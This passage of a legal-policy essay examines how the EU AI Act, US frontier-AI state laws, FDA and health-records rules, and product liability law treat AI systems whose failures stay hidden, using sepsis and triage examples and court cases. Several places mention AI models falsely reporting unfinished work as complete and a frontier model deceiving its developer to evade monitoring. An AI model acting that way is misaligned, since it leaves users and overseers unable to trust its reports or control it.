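The AI Act puts its most demanding duties on developers of "high-risk" systems. It calls developers "providers", a term that also covers companies that sell somebody else's system under their own name. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists hiring, credit scoring and education among the high-risk areas, along with AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Many other consequential uses fall outside the high-risk category. For example, the category covers tools that help judges research the law, but not the chatbot that gave Roberto Mata's lawyers six invented court opinions.

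Article 13 requires the developer to give the deployer instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions must also describe any necessary maintenance and, where appropriate, the input data the system needs and how well it works for particular groups of people. For a sepsis tool, the developer would have to state how accurate it was before deployment and arguably warn that late laboratory results make its scores less reliable.

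"Foreseeable" is broader than "known", so a developer can't omit an obvious problem just because it failed to consider it. But a developer can't describe a fault it had no reason to expect, and a nurse can't learn from instructions written before the sale that tonight's score is missing half its data.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring that failures be inspectable. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", disregard an output and stop the system. They can build the necessary measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to take. The requirement applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it does not specify how quickly an overseer should be able to notice a fault. It also does not expressly require the system to signal a fault, whereas the FAA's rule for aeroplanes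 does.

Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. That may not achieve much by itself, since planted errors misled even the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so developers of other systems have to decide which events are relevant. A log of every scan the lung-clot tool analysed would have revealed the scans that never reached it, provided somebody compared the log with the hospital's own records.

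Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers who have reason to think the system has become dangerous must stop using it and inform the developer and the regulator.

If the instructions do not mention comparing scores with outcomes, a hospital could follow them exactly and still miss a slow decline in accuracy. Six months of logs may also be too little. The accuracy of the tools in Kopanitsa's study fell over 18 to 24 months, so a hospital that kept logs for only the minimum six months would have lost the early results it needed for comparison.

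### Looking for failures after the sale

Article 72 covers failures the developer does not yet know about. It requires developers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how those systems perform for as long as they are in use.

A developer can combine data from many deployers, which may let it detect failures much sooner. The hospital in the earlier example needed five months of cases to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. A developer with data from ten such hospitals would have enough cases in about two weeks, although it would still have to wait for the patients' outcomes.

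But combining data can hide a local fault. If accuracy fell to 85% at only one of the ten hospitals, the average would drop to 89.5%. The developer would need more than 22,000 cases, nearly four years' worth, to detect that drop with the same confidence. So it would also have to check each hospital separately.

The developer also depends on deployers to learn the outcomes. Article 26 requires them to pass on information "where relevant", which leaves room for dispute over how much patient data a hospital must collect and share. The Commission was supposed to write a compulsory template for monitoring plans. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that developers no longer have to follow one. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a template by September 2027.

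Under Article 20, a developer that has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it and, where applicable, inform deployers. A developer whose monitoring showed that its sepsis tool was much less accurate than its instructions stated might therefore have to tell every hospital using it. But the developer would first have to decide that the lower accuracy amounted to non-compliance, and it has a commercial reason not to.

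Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to regulators, meaning incidents or malfunctions that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. It does not cover latent failures that have not yet had such a result. The FAA drew on such harmless failures when it tightened its rule, but an AI regulator relying on Article 73 would not receive reports of them. For medical devices, the article requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

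### Which EU duties apply now?

Almost none of these duties has any practical effect yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their regulators. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that regulators cannot enforce an EU law that is "in force" until it is also "applicable".

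| Duty under the AI Act | Applicable from |
|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties in areas such as hiring, credit and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

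The delay covers Articles 12, 13, 14, 20 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 kept their August 2026 date, but they concern only high-risk systems, and the delay also covers the rules that define those systems, so the two articles will probably have little effect before December 2027. The Commission's original proposal tied the new dates partly to the publication of standards. The final version has fixed dates, so late standards will not postpone the duties again unless the EU changes the law.

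The high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design does not change.

This exemption is poorly suited to hidden failures, because a tool can lose accuracy without any change in its design. If a developer sells a credit-scoring tool to a private bank in early 2027 and never significantly redesigns it, Article 72 would never require the developer to check the tool, even if it became less accurate every year as the bank's customers changed.

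The duties that already apply to most AI systems require much less disclosure. A notice that a customer is talking to a chatbot does not show whether its answers are right. Developers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Companies that build on another developer's model

Article 53, which already applies, covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers must keep documentation up to date and give it to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

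An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model can perform, its permitted uses, its size and information about its training data. The list does not include test results, which the developer must document for regulators to see on request. If those tests show that the model often reports unfinished work as complete, the general duty to explain limitations would probably require the developer to tell a company building an accounting assistant with the model, but the Act does not specify how detailed the explanation must be.

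Article 53 does not require the model's developer to inform the accountant who uses the assistant. A law firm that only subscribes to a chatbot is not entitled to the documentation either, because it is not building a system. Developers of free, open-source models do not have to provide the documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The 2026 amendments mention hidden failures more directly. If a company adapts a general chatbot to screen job applicants, it becomes the developer of a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25, the chatbot's original developer must then tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes" where relevant and give it access for testing. Regulators will be able to fine developers that do not comply.

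The original developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. A separate paragraph requires companies that supply models for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. A buyer may therefore still get the information by negotiating for it. Both provisions will start to apply with the other high-risk duties in December 2027.

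### State laws on the most powerful models

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

All three laws cover "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a few models exceed this threshold, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws apply to any developer whose models users in those states can access. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

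A typical hospital AI tool falls far below the threshold. Training a model with a million parameters on ten million patient records takes very roughly 10^14 operations, about a trillionth of the threshold.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. In California, the report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Deployers can read these documents, but the laws do not require developers to state in them how often a model invents a legal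 citation or overstates what it has done.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". California's definition includes three kinds of event in which somebody has already suffered harm. It also covers a frontier model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This provision is unusual among the AI laws because it requires developers to report hidden misbehaviour before it does any harm. It would not cover an agent that falsely tells an office manager it has finished its work.

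An incident report in Illinois must include the incident's date, why it qualifies and a short, plain description, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These details might help a business that relies on the model, but the law directs the report to public authorities. California exempts individual incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries each year.

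The following table compares incident-reporting deadlines in the three states and under the AI Act. The state deadlines match those in Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Usual deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for a widespread incident or one affecting critical infrastructure | National regulator, or the EU's AI Office for some systems built on the developer's own model |
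| California SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

California and Illinois also require developers to inform law enforcement or another suitable public authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

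These deadlines start only when the developer learns about the incident. If a reportable failure begins on 1 January and the developer discovers it on 1 July, the Illinois report is due by 4 July and the California report by 16 July. That 12-day difference is small compared with the six months before discovery, which none of these deadlines limits.

Illinois also requires large developers to give the state confidential assessments of certain risks, normally every three months. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law. According to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, developers will have to publish the audit reports with redactions. An auditor might discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but a developer could still pass the audit with an undiscovered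 fault in its model, because checking compliance is not the same as searching the model for defects.

### Health software that clinicians can check

American health law gives developers a reason to make their software's advice checkable. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that helps clinicians make decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. As Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* sets out, the software must:

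- not analyse medical images or certain other signals;
- display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- support a health professional's decision or provide recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations.

The lung-clot tool could not qualify because it analyses scans. A program that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's history might qualify if it showed the doctor the patient data and guideline it relied on.

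The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, replaced its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but developers use it to judge whether they need the agency's approval. According to Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the FDA expects developers to meet the last criterion by explaining the software's methods, data, validation and limitations in plain language. It also expects the output to include enough information about the particular patient for the clinician to review the recommendation.

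The FDA's new guidance is more lenient than the old. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, a summary of the software's approach now needs only enough detail for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation. The FDA will also tolerate software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The second change may not make errors harder to catch, since in a study by Spitzer and colleagues, a list of five diagnoses misled radiologists more often than a single diagnosis did.

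Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) also reports that the FDA no longer discusses automation bias and urgency when deciding whether software merely supports a professional's judgement. Urgency still counts under the criterion on independent review, which makes sense because a doctor with only seconds to decide can't review much.

Seeing the basis for a recommendation can help a doctor catch a specific error, such as a dose calculated from the wrong weight. It is much less useful for detecting declining accuracy, because each recommendation can look reasonable even as more of them are wrong. An explanation written by a language model may also be misleading. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended that software also alert clinicians to missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. Such an alert might have given staff a clue that the sepsis tool was becoming less accurate.

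Software that does not qualify for the exemption is subject to the FDA's medical device rules. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. This requirement covers some failures that have not yet hurt anyone, which Article 73 of the AI Act generally does not. But the reports go to the FDA, and it is less clear when a gradual loss of accuracy counts as a malfunction.

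In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency asked for comments on subjects including monitoring after sale, but the paper created no new duties.

### The health-records rule that ends this month

The federal rule that gives health workers the most information about predictive tools is about to lose its disclosure requirements. Since the start of 2025, it has required companies that sell certified electronic health-record systems to describe the predictive tools they supply with them. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users must be able to find a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. Regulators call these descriptions AI model cards, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

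A model card covers a tool's intended uses, uses to avoid, known limitations, training data and test results. It also has entries for how the tool's accuracy is monitored over time and how accurate it is on local patients. A hospital would most need the entry on local accuracy to recognise the sepsis tool's decline, but the rule allows the software to list that information as unavailable.

On 28 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) published a final rule that removes the model-card requirements and developers' duties to manage the risks of these tools. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) adds that annual reviews will end. The old duties remain in force until the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, about three weeks from now.

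National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC based its decision partly on developers' statements that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is a serious objection. The inspection window on the DC-10's cargo door did no good when nobody looked through it, and a busy doctor is unlikely to open a page about a tool's training data.

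But other hospital staff could also use model cards. A hospital committee might read one before buying the tool, and an analyst might use it to decide what to monitor. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements. Low use by doctors is a good reason not to rely on model cards to warn them, but it is a weaker reason to stop giving the cards to hospitals.

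According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), many of the capabilities that ONC no longer requires will likely depend on contracts and market expectations. A large hospital group could probably insist on a model card, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have no one who knows what to ask for.

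### Known limitations, past incidents and live signals

A developer can describe a weakness before anyone uses the system, report an incident afterwards, or build the system to signal faults during use. The last column of the table covers signals that the operator would receive in time to act.

| Rule | Known limitations | Incidents after the event | Live signal to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
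| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Deployers receive them in the instructions | Regulators receive reports, and deployers hear if the developer finds non-compliance | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, but no express duty to signal a fault |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies building on the model receive documentation | The AI Office receives reports about models with systemic risk | No requirement |
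| California, New York and Illinois laws | The public can read reports, mainly about catastrophic risks | State authorities receive reports | No requirement |
| Cures Act exemption | Clinicians receive them as a condition of the exemption | No requirement under the exemption | Clinicians can review the basis for advice, but no duty to signal a fault |
| FDA rules for medical devices | Users receive instructions and warnings | The FDA receives reports, including some malfunctions that hurt nobody | No general requirement for AI, though the FDA can set conditions for particular products |
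| Health-records model cards (until 28 December 2026) | Health workers can read them in the software | No requirement | No requirement |

Developers often have to describe known limitations, and they may have to inform a public authority after serious harm. None of these laws expressly requires an AI system to alert its user when it is failing, or limits how long a failure may stay hidden. Regulators could interpret Article 14 as requiring such an alert for some high-risk systems, but they cannot enforce the article before December 2027.

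## Can a developer be liable because its AI system hid its failures?

If an AI tool fails without any sign and a patient is harmed as a result, the patient can sue the hospital, the tool's developer or both. The claim against the developer is easier if the law treats the tool as a product, because strict liability may then apply. If the tool is a service, the patient usually has to prove negligence or sue under a contract, and patients seldom have a contract with the developer.

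For decades, American law treated software as a service. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that courts generally handled disputes about software under contract law, relying on the terms users accept before using it. But one of the original arguments for strict liability applies well to AI. Lawfare quotes Justice Roger Traynor, who argued in the mid-20th century that manufacturing processes are often valuable secrets and "beyond the ken of the general public". Buyers are even less able to inspect a model with billions of parameters than they were to inspect a factory.

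### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lists software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, AI developers should count as manufacturers under the directive's preamble. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from that date. Tools already on the market before then stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

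Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes are excluded. A patient whose diagnosis came too late can therefore claim, but not a bank customer refused a loan because of a faulty scoring tool, or an accounting firm whose AI agent hid its mistakes.

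Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Claimants do not have to propose a reasonable alternative design, as they do in most US states. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This clearly applies to a smoke alarm and probably to a tool that warns of sepsis. The article does not mention whether users could have noticed the failure, but a court could consider that as one of the circumstances.

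Someone injured by a hidden failure will often lack the evidence to prove it. Article 9 requires the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. This evidence cannot include logs that the system never made. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the developer to present technical material in a form that people can understand.

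Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it also tells courts to presume a defect if:

- the developer fails to disclose evidence under Article 9;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage.

A failure that nobody noticed is hard to call "obvious", although a court might decide that a malfunction is obvious if anyone who later reads the logs could see it. The presumption about safety requirements could become more useful once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. Only a regulator can enforce those duties, but an injured person could still use a breach of them in court. For example, if a medical tool gave its overseers no way to detect anomalies, a patient could argue that it breached Article 14 of the Act and should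 therefore be presumed defective.

Courts must also presume a causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The defences in Article 11 are stricter for software than for a machine that wears out. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, which is roughly what Sears argued about the wringer pin. That defence is not available if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer that can supply updates has that control. So a developer that lets its tool become dangerous by not updating it may be liable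 even if the tool was safe when sold.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The developer has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, and showing that it did not know about the defect is not enough.

Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The longer period applies to latent injuries, not latent defects, so if a fault stays hidden in a tool for 11 years and then causes an immediate injury, the claim is too late unless a substantial modification has restarted the ten-year period.

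### The proposal for Britain

British claimants still rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament wrote with physical goods in mind. The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, published provisional proposals in *Product liability* on 8 October 2026. They would define products to include software and AI systems, however the supplier delivers them.

The Commission has heard that proving a defect can be very difficult in technically complex cases. It proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. It would keep the existing defences but adapt them to digital products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the Commission expects to make final recommendations late that year, so British claimants will wait some time for any new law.

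### American rulings on AI as a product

American courts have no single test for whether an app is a product. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, describes a court that considered an app a product simply because the company had mass-marketed it for profit. Other courts separate an app's design from the content it delivers.

A federal court in Florida took that approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. A mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots. The court allowed claims about design features, such as inadequate age checks, but not claims about the ideas and expression in the chatbot's output. The court decided only whether the case could go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

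The distinction between content and design could help people who sue over hidden failures. A false answer is content, but the lack of a signal that the system had no data or had not checked a source looks more like design. No court seems to have decided this yet. Later suits against OpenAI mostly allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide or violence, which few people would call a hidden failure.

A closer case involves Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he reached down for a dropped phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The claimants argued that Tesla's marketing had led drivers to trust Autopilot too much. Tesla replied that it told drivers to pay attention at all times, and that McGee had his foot on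 the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and McGee two-thirds. With punitive damages, Tesla's share came to about $243 million, and the company said it would appeal. Juries do not explain their verdicts, and this verdict does not bind other courts. But it suggests that a general instruction to stay alert may not protect a company if users have other reasons to believe the system will catch their mistakes.

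Congress could replace this patchwork with one rule. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make AI systems products under federal law. According to PolicySoup's summary, also titled *AI LEAD Act*, developers would be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

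Under the bill, individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that they could sue even over harm that occurred before the bill became law, which raises questions of fairness. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, opponents fear that unclear liability would deter start-ups, while supporters argue that the bill would make companies think about safety during design. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

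### A triage tool that loses its laboratory feed

Suppose an emergency department uses an AI tool that scores each patient from 0 to 100 on vital signs and blood tests. Patients who score above 60 see a doctor within ten minutes. One night, the connection to the laboratory fails. The tool fills the gaps with typical values and keeps producing scores that look normal. A woman with sepsis gets a score of 35, waits four hours and loses a leg. When the developer later reruns the software with her real blood results, her score is 75.

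Her lawyers would propose an alternative design that checks when the last laboratory result arrived. If none has arrived for 30 minutes, the tool stops showing scores and shows staff the reason. Suppose the check costs $300,000 to build and $400,000 a year to run, including the time staff lose to false alerts. Across the developer's 200 hospitals, failures like this one cause four serious injuries a year, at $500,000 each. If the check prevented three in five of them, it would save $1.2 million a year. That is more than the $700,000 it costs in its first year, so the design would pass the risk-utility test.

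A score based on vital signs alone could be better than no score, as the developer might argue, but the tool could clearly mark that score as partial.

A warning would cost almost nothing. To be useful, it would need to explain that the tool silently replaces missing results with typical values and that the hospital should monitor the connection itself. In many US states, the maker of a medical product can meet its duty to warn by warning medical professionals instead of patients. This warning might have led the hospital's IT department to set up an alarm, but it would have done little to help a night-shift nurse who had never seen the manual. Because an inexpensive design change was available, the developer could not safely rely on the warning alone.

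The patient must also show that the safer design would probably have saved her leg. That depends on whether staff would have reacted and whether earlier treatment would have worked. Suppose doctors estimate that earlier treatment had a 70% chance of working.

| Alternative design | Chance that staff would have acted | Chance that she would have kept her leg |
|---|---|---|
| Small "data missing" icon beside the score | 20% | 14% |
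| Alert that staff must dismiss | 60% | 42% |
| No score until the data return | 90% | 63% |

Only the last design gets the claimant above 50%. The 20% figure is close to the share of drug-interaction alerts that clinicians do not override. A claimant is therefore better off proposing a design that fails safely than one that adds another on-screen warning.

The hospital may also be at fault, since it is responsible for its own network. An American jury could divide the blame, as one did between Tesla and McGee. Under the European Union's directive, the hospital's share would not reduce what the developer owes the patient, but the developer could try to recover part of the payment from the hospital under national law. The patient would also benefit from the presumption of a causal link, because late treatment is the kind of harm this defect would cause.

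A slow decline in accuracy is a much harder basis for a claim. Suppose a tool used to miss 15 of every 100 patients with sepsis and now misses 20. Only five of those 20 would have been caught before, so each missed patient has a 25% chance of being one of them. Unless something else distinguishes a particular patient, nobody can prove that the decline caused their injury until the miss rate has more than doubled, so a developer could injure hundreds of people this way without being held liable to any of them.

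### The same injury from an undetectable fault

Now suppose the laboratory connection works, but the tool gives the woman a low score because of a weakness left by its training. The weakness appears only with a rare combination of symptoms and medicines. The developer tested the tool carefully, and no method available before the injury could have revealed it.

In most of the United States, she would probably lose a claim against the developer. "The same tool without the fault" does not count as an alternative design unless someone can explain how to build it. The developer was not careless, and it could not have warned about a weakness it had no means of finding. A general warning that the tool sometimes errs would probably not have changed what the nurse did.

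Her best reply would be that staff did not need to understand the fault to catch its effect. Many hospitals already calculate an early-warning score by adding up points for abnormal vital signs. The developer could have shown that score beside its own and flagged large disagreements. If her pulse and blood pressure were alarming, a flag would have drawn attention to her whatever had gone wrong inside the model. It would not have helped if only her blood tests were abnormal. A failure that nobody can diagnose may still be inspectable, so courts would be wrong to assume otherwise just because an expert has testified that nobody understands the model.

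She would have a better chance in the EU, where she could argue, without proposing any alternative, that the tool was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The developer would then rely on the defence for undiscoverable defects, which depends on the knowledge available when the product reached the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. If the tool went on sale in 2027, researchers published a way to find the weakness in 2028 and the injury happened in 2029, a developer that could still have updated the tool would probably lose the defence.

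The meaning of "could be discovered" is less clear when methods work only some of the time. The best tool in the original AuditBench study helped an investigating agent identify planted behaviours in 58% of attempts. A developer could argue that a defect was undiscoverable because a competent audit might well have missed it, and the patient could reply that the developer should have run the audit several times. The directive does not specify how likely discovery must be. Since the developer has the burden of proof, uncertainty ought to favour the patient.

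Article 18 allows member states to remove this defence, either by keeping existing rules or by adopting new ones for specific categories of product. Patients with the same injury from the same tool could therefore get different legal results in different countries.

### Would an explainable model be less accurate?

A claimant might argue that the developer should have used a simpler model whose reasoning staff could follow. The developer's natural defence is that simpler models can be less accurate. Suppose its tool detects 85% of sepsis cases and a points system that nurses can check by hand detects 78%. In 1,000 patients with sepsis, the points system would miss 70 more cases. An alternative design has to be safer overall, so the claimant's argument fails unless nurses would catch more than 70 extra errors because they could see how the score was calculated.

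A developer cannot use the defence that a monitor makes the model worse if the monitor does not change the model. The check on the laboratory feed reads only the times at which results arrive, so the tool's accuracy on complete data stays the same. Logging, counting the scans that reach a tool and displaying a separate early-warning score also leave the model unchanged, although all these additions cost money and can produce false alerts.

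The argument that safety and accuracy conflict is stronger for methods that change how a developer trains a model. For instance, Feng and colleagues made a small model report its failures more consistently, but it became worse at solving the puzzles. A court would need to ask what the proposed measure changes before accepting the argument.

### Can a claimant rely on the malfunction itself?

All of this requires an expert on AI systems to explain what the developer should have built, and few injured people can afford one. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, the law professor Mark Geistfeld notes that many scholars think AI is too opaque for claimants to prove negligence or a defect in the ordinary way. These scholars would make companies that sell AI pay for the injuries it causes, with or without a defect. Geistfeld thinks the theory behind this tilts the analysis towards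 strict liability.

Geistfeld, the reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, makes a narrower proposal of his own. His *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) starts from the Third Restatement, which defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. This definition is sensible for an airbag. The manufacturer intends the airbag to inflate under specific physical conditions, and if it meets that specification, it has not malfunctioned even if a passenger still gets hurt.

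But developers often give AI safety measures broad goals, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from what the developer intended, however good the system is. A company that added a safety measure would be strictly liable whenever the measure was less than perfect. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises companies for trying to reduce harm.

He would return to an older idea in the Second Restatement and ask whether the product performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. People adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers do not expect it to remove all risk, so an injury alone does not prove a malfunction.

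On that test, the patient in the laboratory case would not need to describe a better design, because hospitals do not expect a tool to invent blood results and present the score as normal. The test helps less with the undetectable weakness if the developer had honestly warned that some errors would remain. Much would depend on how specific a warning has to be, because a developer should not be able to lower everyone's expectations by printing "AI can make mistakes" on every screen. It is also uncertain whose expectations should count, because the patient probably never knew the hospital was using the tool.

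In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School proposes a way to reach a similar result within negligence law. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the claimant would be able to reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could then find for the claimant but would not have to. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

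The model for this is an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a jury infer negligence from certain kinds of accident. Courts sometimes apply it only if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks control is a poor guide for AI. He suggests instead that a model could count as malfunctioning if it does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or if it violates a clear expectation of safety. His main examples are chatbots that encourage suicide or confirm a psychotic user's delusions.

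He also gives a practical reason. The people best able to explain a frontier model mostly work or have worked for AI companies. Many outside testers rely on those companies for access to their systems, so a claimant may have trouble finding an expert willing to testify.

His doctrine suits flagrant behaviour better than mistakes that are hard to notice. A low score for a sick patient does not look like a malfunction, because good tools also miss some patients. The woman in the laboratory case would first have to discover that the connection had failed, and by then she would have most of the evidence for an ordinary design claim. If the developer answered with proof of careful testing, she would also want to show the jury how little it would have cost to check for missing data.

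So neither proposal requires a claimant to prove that the developer could have made the failure visible, but evidence that it could have would help under both. It would rebut the developer's claim that it took care, and help show what a hospital was entitled to expect.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to broad strict liability partly because AI has benefits that developers don't get paid for. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses, it might make its model refuse to answer useful questions. He also warns that liability of any kind can discourage a company from looking for its model's faults, because investigating and disclosing them may create evidence against it. This matters especially for hidden failures, because the developer is often the only party able to find them.

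Legislatures could add extra damages if a developer did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not hire independent investigators. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough and concludes that regulators need the power to require investigation before anyone is hurt.

### The lawyer who lost his fee

In practice, the professional who relied on an AI tool may be the one held responsible. In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), the court had appointed Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer, to represent John Farris in an appeal against a prison sentence. Howe had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, to produce a first draft of the brief. He then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

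Three quotations in the brief did not appear in the sources it cited. The sources were real, unlike the cases in Roberto Mata's brief, so a lawyer who checked only whether each one existed would have found nothing wrong. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *Washington*, when the court had upheld that sentence.

Howe admitted the errors and had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from it and sent its opinion to the chief judge to consider discipline. Farris, who had done nothing wrong, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The judges held that lawyers must check every citation, even when the tool comes from a trusted legal publisher. Three weeks earlier, in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.* (2026), other judges of the same court, the Sixth Circuit, had punished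 two lawyers for more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. Those lawyers refused to say whether they had used AI.

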